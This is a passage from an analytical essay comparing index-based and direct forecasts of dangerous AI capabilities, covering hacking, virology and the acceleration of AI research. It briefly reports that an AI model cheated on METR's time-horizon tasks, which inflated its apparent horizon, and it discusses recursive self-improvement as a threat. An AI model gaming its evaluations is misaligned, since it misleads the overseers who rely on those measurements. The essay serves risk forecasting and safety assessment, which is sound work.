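| Index, with a conversion fitted to 20 models spread over the last 42 index points | 0.81 | factor of 1.9 |
| Same conversion, once the new model's index value is available | 0.51 | factor of 1.6 |

A long index series does little by itself to improve the forecast. A conversion fitted to five models has the same weakness as a trend through five results, because both extrapolate far beyond a small cluster of points. Most of the improvement comes from running the hacking test on more models. Testing old record-setters would also lengthen the direct trend, but the conversion can use recent small models too, which a trend of the best models must leave out.

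The case favors the index by treating every model's residual as independent, although models from the same company tend to share strengths and weaknesses. Twenty models from four companies may therefore contain much less information than twenty independent models would.

### When each forecast wins

If both forecasters use the same models and fit straight lines by least squares, their slopes are related exactly:

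slope of the direct trend = b × slope of the index trend + slope of u over time

The two forecasts therefore differ only if the residuals have drifted, for instance because hacking has improved faster than the index suggests. Epoch AI's figures of 14 index points a year and five points per doubling imply that time horizons double every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that the AI Security Institute got directly from METR's software results.

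An index is unlikely to show a different rate of progress. It helps mainly because it lets forecasters pool more data and is available before anyone has tested for the dangerous capability. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it doesn't measure every model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measured time horizon. Ordinary benchmark results are often published when the model is released.

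Both forecasts face the same future scatter, so it cancels out of the comparison. The index-derived forecast has the smaller expected squared error when

b² × (error in the index trend) + (error from a and b) + (error from drift)² < (error in the direct trend)

In the invented case, with 20 models in the conversion, the condition is 0.14 + 0.15 + drift² < 1.98. The index forecast is expected to be more accurate unless drift puts it off by more than 1.3 doublings, or about five and a half months of progress. If the direct forecaster also had 13 results over two years, the right-hand side would fall to 0.45, and the direct forecast would be expected to be more accurate once drift exceeded 0.4 doublings.

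The index is the better choice when a dangerous capability has a short record and a stable relationship with general capability. But a drift of five months in that relationship is plausible. Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was five or six months larger than its estimated lead on the public index, and a lasting shift of that size would roughly cancel the index's advantage even when the capability has only five results on record. Ho and colleagues similarly concede that extending a benchmark's own trend may be more useful when a single number describes the benchmark poorly.

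### From a predicted score to a threshold

The size of the error matters for more than the width of an interval, because it determines the chance of crossing a threshold. Take the forecast of 23 hours and a threshold of 40 hours, which is 0.8 doublings higher. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the horizon has passed 40 hours is:

- under 1% if the forecaster counts only the uncertainty about yearly growth, a standard deviation of about 0.3 doublings
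- 19% with a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings, as for the 20-model conversion
- 31% with a standard deviation of 1.6 doublings, as for the five hacking results

Leaving out u and the conversion error would make an early crossing look almost impossible. When the threshold is above the central forecast, a less precise forecast should raise concern about an early crossing.

These are probabilities of a test result, but developers set most thresholds in terms of real-world ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% time horizons estimated from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use on their own research work. For the same models, the index-derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Both gaps are more than five doublings, far larger than any error in the invented case.

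The comparison is one commentator's calculation, and the companies' staff may give their AI systems a very different mix of tasks from METR's. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. If the gap were constant, the forecaster could correct for it by lowering the intercept a and keeping the slope b. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case b is wrong too.

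### What breaks the conversion

All of these calculations assume that the line continues beyond the models used to fit it. METR's longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16, so forecasts of longer horizons rest on almost no data. Measurements become unreliable even before that point. Cotra reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more for models with long horizons. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

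The true relationship may also be curved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while outside that range the relationship was close to linear. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A conversion fitted across the 2-to-30-minute range will probably be too steep for the longer tasks that matter now.

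Scores near zero cause a different problem, because a forecaster can't get a reliable slope from a handful of correct answers. In data that Epoch AI published with an early version of its index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an index value of 130 and scored 1% on FrontierMath, and Kimi K2 had a value of about 135 and scored 2%. For a model at 150, a straight line through those two results predicts 5%, and the S-shaped curve from the index formula predicts about 15%. GPT-5, at 150, scored 25%. The curve came closer, but it would have predicted about 61% if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.5% instead of 1%. Tests of the most dangerous capabilities often start out with scores this low.

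When uplift is measured as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, the ratio is infinite if nobody can do the task unaided and at least one assisted person succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a warning flag for a new capability. This may be the most important result an uplift trial can produce, but a straight-line conversion from an index can't predict it.

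Dangerous tasks also tend to require several skills at once. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a model must complete each one on the first try. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes the attack 3% of the time, compared with 19% at 95% reliability and 72% at 99%. Reliability at each step could rise smoothly with the index while completed attacks went from rare to routine within a few months. Real models can retry failed steps and the steps aren't equally hard, so the jump may come at a different point, but a straight-line forecast from the index would still miss it. It is safer to convert the index into reliability at each step and then calculate the chance of a complete attack.

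Finally, a and b hold only while developers keep the same training priorities. The error formula omits the risk that those priorities change, because it assumes new residuals will resemble the old ones.

### Combining the two

Economists have long faced the same choice between a series' own history and a summary of everything else. James Stock and Mark Watson, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), used principal component analysis to condense 215 monthly US series into a few common factors. They then forecast eight individual series, including industrial production and measures of inflation, up to two years ahead. In simulated forecasts for 1970 to 1998, the factor-based method beat forecasts that used only a series' own past. Their framework also lets the forecaster use both kinds of information:

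future value = constant + effect of the common factors + effect of the series' own recent values + error

The precedent is encouraging, but Stock and Watson had decades of monthly data, while a forecaster of dangerous capabilities may have five results from tests that change every year.

The closest equivalent for AI is to add part of the latest residual to the index-derived forecast:

predicted S = a + b × (predicted C) + ρ × (latest residual)

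Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the residual that the forecaster expects to persist. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 1.9 times the one predicted from its index score. If the conversion gave 10 hours for Anthropic's next model and ρ were 0.5, the forecast would be 10 × √1.9 ≈ 14 hours. Forecasters can estimate ρ from how well residuals have persisted between successive models from one company, though there are few such pairs. A lower value is appropriate if the latest residual is noisy.

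For hacking, the gap between a model's Cyber ECI and its general score can serve as the residual. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty of each cyber score by refitting the benchmarks' difficulties 200 times and, for each refit, randomly resampling the model's cyber results 10 times. The middle 90% of the resulting 2,000 estimates form the interval, so a forecaster can see when a lead in hacking depends on only a few tests. The Cyber ECI can't show a steady drift, so forecasters need a separate measure, such as expert hours, to detect one.

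Another option is to replace the general index with predictors chosen for each danger, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for uplift. Well-chosen predictors make u smaller, but each one adds a coefficient to estimate, which increases the error from a and b. A dozen tested models are probably too few to estimate coefficients for much more than the index and one domain test. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task should predict results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. At 0.25, the standard deviation of the residual is still √0.75 ≈ 87% of the original spread, so the stand-in would barely narrow the forecast.

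Forecasters can also make both forecasts and average them. If the relationship with the index holds in the invented case, a plain average has an error variance of about 1.1, slightly worse than the index-derived forecast's 0.8 and much better than the direct forecast's 2.5. If the relationship drifts enough to put the index-derived forecast off by two doublings, and the direct results capture that drift, the index-derived forecast's average squared error rises to 4.8, while the average's rises only to 2.1. By averaging, a forecaster who can't tell whether the relationship is drifting accepts slightly less accuracy if it holds in exchange for protection against a much larger error if it doesn't.

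## Which forecasts have been more accurate so far?

Only real forecasts with known outcomes can show how often the relationship with the index drifts, but few exist, and researchers have seldom made both kinds for the same target and date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a direct comparison, testing six ways of predicting the best score any model will have reached on a benchmark by a given date.

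### A contest on past models

In two of the six methods, the forecaster fits an S-shaped curve in one step. It runs from a model's release date, or from the computing power behind its training, to its score:

score = σ(a × date + b)

This is a direct forecast, since it uses only the benchmark's own history. In the other four methods the forecaster first predicts a measure of general capability, G, and then converts it:

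G = c × date + d

score = σ(e × G + f)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of G, the first principal component of the benchmark scores and the Elo ratings from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena). They fitted the line for G to record-setting models only, but the conversion to every model they had, which gave them the extra data that makes an index attractive in theory.

The contest covered 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the best scores in the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points:

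| Starting from | One step | Two steps, through Elo | Two steps, through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

For forecasts that start from a date, first predicting a general index cut the error by a quarter to a third. But the least accurate method also had two steps, so this approach helps only if the forecaster can predict the index well.

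In a separate test, the researchers gave the formula each model's actual general score instead of a predicted one. The typical error across all models was 6.8 points with the first component and 8.0 with Elo, compared with 14.6 for a forecast from the release date alone. They excluded the target benchmark when calculating the component, so the result isn't circular.

This is limited evidence for the index. Record-setting models are rare, so each error figure depends on a handful of scores, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. The targets were also ordinary benchmarks, where general capability explains scores well. Comparing the same forecasting methods on hacking or virology tests would provide more direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, and the index might not be more accurate there.

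### Predictions for the start of 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. SWE-bench Verified covers software engineering. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench poses open-ended problems in machine-learning research, where a score of 0 matches the code a model starts from and 1 matches human experts. They used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its score, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating.

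The forecast has two versions. The weak-elicitation version uses results from running every model with the same simple tools and a limit of two million tokens. The strong-elicitation version adds the best results on public leaderboards, from set-ups tuned by other people. The difference was large on software, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up.

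They published no one-step forecasts for these tests, so the paper alone can't settle which method did better. But the website AI Digest had put the same three questions to the public around the turn of the year, and most of those who answered were forecasting the test itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median answers and the results at the end of 2025:

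| Test | Through Elo, weak elicitation | Through Elo, strong elicitation | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the two questions about software and hacking, the strong-elicitation forecast missed by 11 points on average and the survey by 14. With only two questions, that difference is too small to show which was more accurate. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right and the Elo forecast was far too low. However, the Elo forecast relied on scores from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation. Some survey participants had also seen early results from OpenAI's o3, which weren't in the data that Pimpale and colleagues used. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might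 have done better.

The misses are easier to compare in months. Pimpale and colleagues expected Cybench scores to reach 90% in December 2026. A curve through that point and their 66% forecast for January 2026 reaches 82% in about July 2026, so the forecast was roughly half a year too late. The same calculation for SWE-bench Verified gives 81% in about October 2025, so models ended the year about three months behind the software forecast. They expected expert level on RE-Bench in December 2026, which was at least a year too late. Their 95% interval for that date included the outcome but ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

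Both methods gave forecasts that were slightly too high for software and much too low for hacking. People who forecast Cybench scores directly predicted their rise no better than a formula that inferred hacking ability from voters' chatbot preferences, so the error doesn't favour either method.

### The index line in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November was about six points above Epoch AI's September 2026 trend line. The line rises 14.2 points a year and reaches 174 in mid-April 2027, so the record came a little over five months ahead of the trend.

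An error of five months is large for a forecast that extended only five months past its last record-setting model, released in June. The line implied a gain of about six points over that period, but the frontier gained nearly twice as much. A forecaster who trusted the line's 90% interval would have given a score that high about a one in twenty chance.

GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, also scored above the September line. Bogaart and colleagues put its score at 169, which the line reaches only in the second week of December. The older trend in Ho and colleagues' paper did slightly worse than the September line. Adding about 13 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 166 or 167 for November 2026, an error of about seven months.

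Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian fit and its new benchmarks make all these figures less certain, because either could have stretched or compressed the scale above GPT-5's score of 150. A fair evaluation would compare June's models with November's on the same version of the index. If the new version also gives the June models higher scores than before, the forecast was off by less than five months.

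The error in the index is only the first part of the total error in a forecast of danger. Epoch AI's early rule of thumb was that each five-point rise in the index doubles the time horizon. By that rule, a six-point miss would have made a time horizon derived from the line too short by a factor of about 2.3, even with a perfect conversion.

### Three forecasts for one model

Claude Mythos Preview gave index forecasters an unusual opportunity, because several of them predicted its 50% time horizon before METR had published a measurement:

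- Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted capability scores to the time horizons of 14 reasoning models, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted about 16 hours.
- abstatisticalconsulting used Anthropic's AECI and predicted 40.3 hours.
- *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also started from the AECI. It converted the model's gain over Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings and arrived at 87 hours.

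The highest of these three forecasts is more than five times the lowest, a gap of 2.4 doublings or about ten months of progress, even though the indices behind them had fitted past models very well. Nobody can say which was closest, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The 80% horizon is short enough for METR to measure, and abstatisticalconsulting's forecast of it was too high by 0.8 doublings, or three to four months. Even that comparison is unreliable because METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Nobody can check the blog's predictions for Claude Opus 4.7, which were 18.8 hours for the 50% horizon and 2.6 hours for the 80% horizon, because METR listed no horizon for that model. The blog also pointed out that Anthropic had at first given the fixed score of 130 to the wrong one of two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

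Index-derived forecasts of time horizons don't seem to err in a consistent direction. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 was too low by nearly a factor of two, and the one for Mythos Preview was too high by almost as much. Such errors might average out over many models, but they are large for decisions about the next model.

Direct forecasts of the time horizon have run into the same measurement problem. In January 2026 Cotra extended the horizon's past trend and predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. That may well be right, but the forecast's accuracy could depend on how METR counts cheating. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) reported that METR found a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol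 if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The first figure is below Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, and the second is far above it.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A forecast such as "the horizon will double every four months" is therefore easier to score fairly than "the horizon will be 24 hours".

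### The cyber doubling time

The AI Security Institute's published growth rates for AI hacking changed quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is 5.9-fold growth a year.

The Institute's estimate of yearly growth doubled in three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Institute does not call either estimate a prediction, so it is unfair to count them as failed forecasts. But anyone who had used the November figure to plan for 2026 would have expected much slower progress than occurred.

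The revision also shows the limits of the Institute's leave-one-out check, which tests whether the result depends on any one model but can't show whether the next few models will follow the same trend. The Institute's estimate three months earlier had been far outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

By autumn 2025, software time horizons, a more general measure, had been doubling about every four months since 2024. A forecaster who assumed that hacking would keep pace with software would have expected roughly eightfold growth in a year. Given the later results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that was a better forecast than the Institute's own 2.8-fold. This is probably the clearest case so far of a broader series predicting better than a direct one, and it fits the theory, since the Institute had few models to work with.

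One weakness of this case is that the forecaster also had to choose the recent software trend over the long-run one. From 2019 to 2025, software horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, or grew a little less than fourfold. A forecast using that rate would have been only slightly more accurate than one using the Institute's November figure, so the choice of period mattered about as much as the choice of series.

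Mythos Preview then affected the two series very differently. According to the Institute, adding it to METR's software results shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. In hacking, the model was so far above the trend that the Institute couldn't say whether a new, faster trend had begun. The software trend was steadier, but that also means it gave little sign of a jump in the dangerous domain. (METR's early version of the model accounts for some of the difference.)

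The Institute's later results don't establish the current rate, because the successes on Zero Energy give no doubling time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The description is reasonable, but nobody can check a predicted growth rate against it.

### Surveys of general and dangerous capabilities

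AI Digest's survey for 2025 allows a different comparison, because the same people answered questions about general benchmarks, a hacking test and companies' risk levels. Most of the roughly 420 participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

Participants predicted results on the general benchmarks well. Their median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%. They did worst on Cybench, missing by 20 points. Participants could also give ranges that they were 80% sure of. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained the result, but for Cybench only 70% did.

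Based on participants' stated reasons, Epoch AI suspects two causes for the Cybench miss. Some participants argued that the test was hard without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so they were forecasting disclosure as well as capability. This problem especially affects direct forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because companies have more reason to withhold results on hacking than on mathematics.

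AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the Project's staff who shared their names all finished in roughly the top tenth of the survey, which it helped write. They did particularly well on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but their worst answers were on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. They may have been right about hacking because they expected rapid AI progress in general, not because they had special insight into hacking.

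The questions on risk levels asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models during 2025:

| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

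The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower scores are better. Forecasts on the three resolved questions about official judgments of danger average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three questions prove little, but on this evidence the participants were good at predicting test scores and no better than chance at predicting official judgments of danger.

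However, a risk level is a strange thing to forecast, because OpenAI decides it and a cautious company can raise it before it has proof. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Forecasters who doubted that models gave novices much help could therefore have been right about that but still wrong about the risk level OpenAI would choose. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial in summer 2025 found only a modest effect.

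The survey for 2026 closed in January and can't be scored until the year ends. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizons, which avoids some of the problems with forecasting levels. Traders in a Manifold betting market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, have given slightly better than even odds to a doubling time below four months.

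### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The panel's forecasts of AI progress have been much too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts were too pessimistic, but the test was so small that it exaggerates their apparent five-year error. A reader's comment under the report points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each. With 15 problems,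 a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

The next example is closer to a direct comparison with the index. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year had already occurred.

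A simple trend would have been more accurate than the experts' median forecast. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every 4.2 months gives about 6 hours by the end of December. That month's index-derived forecast of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview was too high for that model, but it would probably also have been closer than the experts' median as a forecast for the end of the year.

The panel's longer forecast will be a stronger test. The median expert expected a horizon of 8 hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The same trend reaches 8 hours in early 2027. People may have good reasons to expect a slowdown that extrapolating the trend would miss, but none has occurred so far.

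Human judgment is not always too conservative. AI Digest's participants were close on most benchmarks and too high on one. They had volunteered for a survey about rapid AI progress, and half of them expected human-level machines within about five years, while the Institute's median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050. Results from a "direct forecast by experts" depend heavily on which experts the organiser invites.

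### When would AI match the virologists?

The largest miss, by five years or more, was in biology. Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did better than 94% of the individual virologists on questions in their own specialities, and the Institute judged that it had already matched the top team.

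Unexpectedly fast general progress can't explain this. Epoch AI gives o3 a general score of 147.1, and its trend line for that week was at 145.7, so the model was only about one month ahead. (Epoch AI fitted the line later, with o3 in the data, but one model among 13 doesn't move it much.) The experts must have misjudged what a model at that level could do on a virology test. An index would not have helped them unless they also had earlier models' virology scores to convert it with, and those scores would have improved a direct forecast too. Earlier models had probably come close, and few people outside the companies and the test's designers knew it.

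The experts also estimated how dangerous such a model would be. The study defined a catastrophe as a human-caused biological event that kills more than 100,000 people or does more than a trillion dollars of damage. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post from 2025, lists the median estimates of the yearly risk:

| Condition | Biology experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI capability | 0.3% | 0.38% |
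| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI gives non-experts strong practical help in trials | 2.3% | 3% |

If the experts meant these numbers, their error about the date mattered a great deal, because by their own estimate the yearly risk from 2025 was five times what they had expected for the rest of the decade.

The record is too short to test whether the 1.5% estimate is right. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, the probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.985⁵ ≈ 93%. If it is 0.3%, the probability is 98.5%, which is only 1.06 times as high. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe for that ratio to reach 20. Forecasters can check when a capability arrives, but they will have to rely on argument to estimate the resulting risk.

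The blog post's author also expected AI to help experts develop new biological weapons from late 2026, partly because METR's time horizons, a general measure of AI progress, were on course to reach 8 hours at 50% success in April 2026 and at 80% success around December. The first milestone arrived about two months early, with Claude Opus 4.6. But the author calls time horizons "at best very weak proxies" for biological capabilities, so even a good forecast of time horizons is very little evidence that the biological forecast is right.

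### What a fair comparison would need

There is some evidence for the index in all this, mostly from the contest on past models and the cyber doubling time. But most of the forecasts for 2026 were too low whatever the method, because progress was faster than in the data behind them. To compare methods, one has to remove the shared part of each error:

error of the index-derived forecast − error of the direct forecast

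Both methods missed badly on Cybench, with errors of −16 and −20 points. The small 4-point difference between those errors is all we can learn about the methods from this question.

Such differences are informative only if both forecasters predict the same thing on the same day from the same data, and few of the forecasts above meet that standard. Targets also differ in difficulty. A method that predicts FrontierMath to within 1 point but Cybench only to within 20 isn't necessarily worse at forecasting Cybench, since scores in the middle of an S-shaped curve can move 20 points in a few months, while scores near the top hardly move. Measuring errors in months instead of points makes them more comparable.

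How many questions would be enough? Suppose that one method's typical error is really two months smaller than the other's, and that the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of five months. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting such an advantage gives

n ≈ (2.8 × 5 ÷ 2)² = 49

so about 50 independent questions would do. But questions from the same months aren't independent. A single model like Mythos Preview can push up results in hacking, software and research at once. If the differences within one period have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of questions leaves an uncertainty of 5 × √0.2 ≈ 2.2 months, larger than the advantage itself. It would then take about ten separate periods to detect it. With half-yearly rounds of forecasts, that is five years.

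Researchers could get an answer sooner by repeating Pimpale and colleagues' comparison on old data from hacking and biology tests. They would have to keep all later results, including later revisions of the index, out of both forecasts. They would also have to include tests on which early models scored almost zero. Using only tests on which scores rose smoothly would make both methods look more accurate than they are, and would leave out the sudden jumps that matter most for safety.

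Organisers of new forecasts need to set the scoring rules in advance, including which version of a model counts, how many tokens and which tools it gets, and whether cheating is scored as a failure. They also need a test that can measure performance well above the predicted level. Otherwise, it will be impossible to tell which forecast was most accurate, as happened with the three forecasts of 16, 40 and 87 hours for Mythos Preview.

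## Does an index measure the danger itself when AI speeds up AI research?

If AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, progress could become too fast for developers and governments to respond to. The speed of general progress is then part of what people fear, and a capability index measures it directly. To forecast hacking or laboratory uplift from a general index, forecasters must first convert index scores into estimates of those specific capabilities.

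Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a capability threshold for this danger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. This doubling counts only if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explains a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

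A bend in an index can show that the pace has doubled. It can't show the cause, or whether the acceleration will continue.

### How analysts find a bend

The usual method is to fit a line that can change slope once:

- up to the break at time T, capability = a + b₁t
- after the break, capability = a + b₁T + b₂(t − T)

The ratio b₂ ÷ b₁ measures the acceleration. Ho and colleagues let the data determine T as well as the slopes.

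In their simulations, the method usually detected a twofold speed-up within two or three months. Noise affected detection time the most, and eight times as much noise made detection take about four times as long. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference, with a fourfold speed-up only slightly easier to detect than a twofold one.

False alarms are the larger problem. The rate averaged 38% but ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled, and the method detects 90% of real doublings. After an alarm, the chance that the doubling is real is

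(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 37%

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

Five months of scores on the public index were not enough to distinguish a doubling in the pace of progress from one unusually good model. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, when Epoch AI's trend line was at 162, the frontier would have reached 174 on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored exactly 174, but that was also about the upper limit of the 90% interval for an unchanged pace.

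### One bend, several causes

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of progress. For each measure it compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. It fitted each curve to the early results, predicted the later ones, and repeated this, adding one result to the fit each time. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the next six months.

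| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | Strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Strong |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Strong |
| WeirdML index | Writing working code in five attempts, without outside tools | None |

On the three measures that accelerated, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. This may be because developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, or because the record is too short, with only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

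The clearest bend so far, in 2024, occurred because developers found a better way to train models and used more computing power to run them. It probably wasn't a sign that AI was improving itself. Faster growth in training compute or a new selection of benchmarks could produce a similar bend.

The shape of the line after the bend might help distinguish these causes. A new training method should change the slope once and then produce another straight line. If AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement should speed up the next, and the line should keep getting steeper. But several steepening curves predicted the data about as well as the pair of straight lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

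How much progress appears to accelerate also depends on the measure. Epoch AI put the 2024 acceleration at 90% on its own index and 40% on METR's time horizon, although both figures cover much the same models and period. The first is close to a doubling, so whether progress reaches a threshold of twice the earlier pace depends partly on the measure chosen.

### Anthropic's slope and its threshold

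Anthropic applied this kind of analysis to its own index, the AECI, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's estimates of the new slope ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the old one. At the top of that range, the two months since Claude Opus 4.6 had brought 2 × 4.28 ≈ 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. The range is wide partly because one outstanding model at the end of a short trend line strongly affects the line's slope.

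*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, reports that Anthropic accepted that the bend was real but attributed it to advances by human researchers. It adds that the slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to later ones. If Mythos Preview sped up research at Anthropic, the AECI would show it only after the company had built and tested its successors.

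The later estimates were less erratic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed, though Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue this from public models alone.

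Anthropic publicly judged the speed-up to be below the threshold until November. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

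The position changed while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner reports that in the next version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

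One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is a forecast of where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

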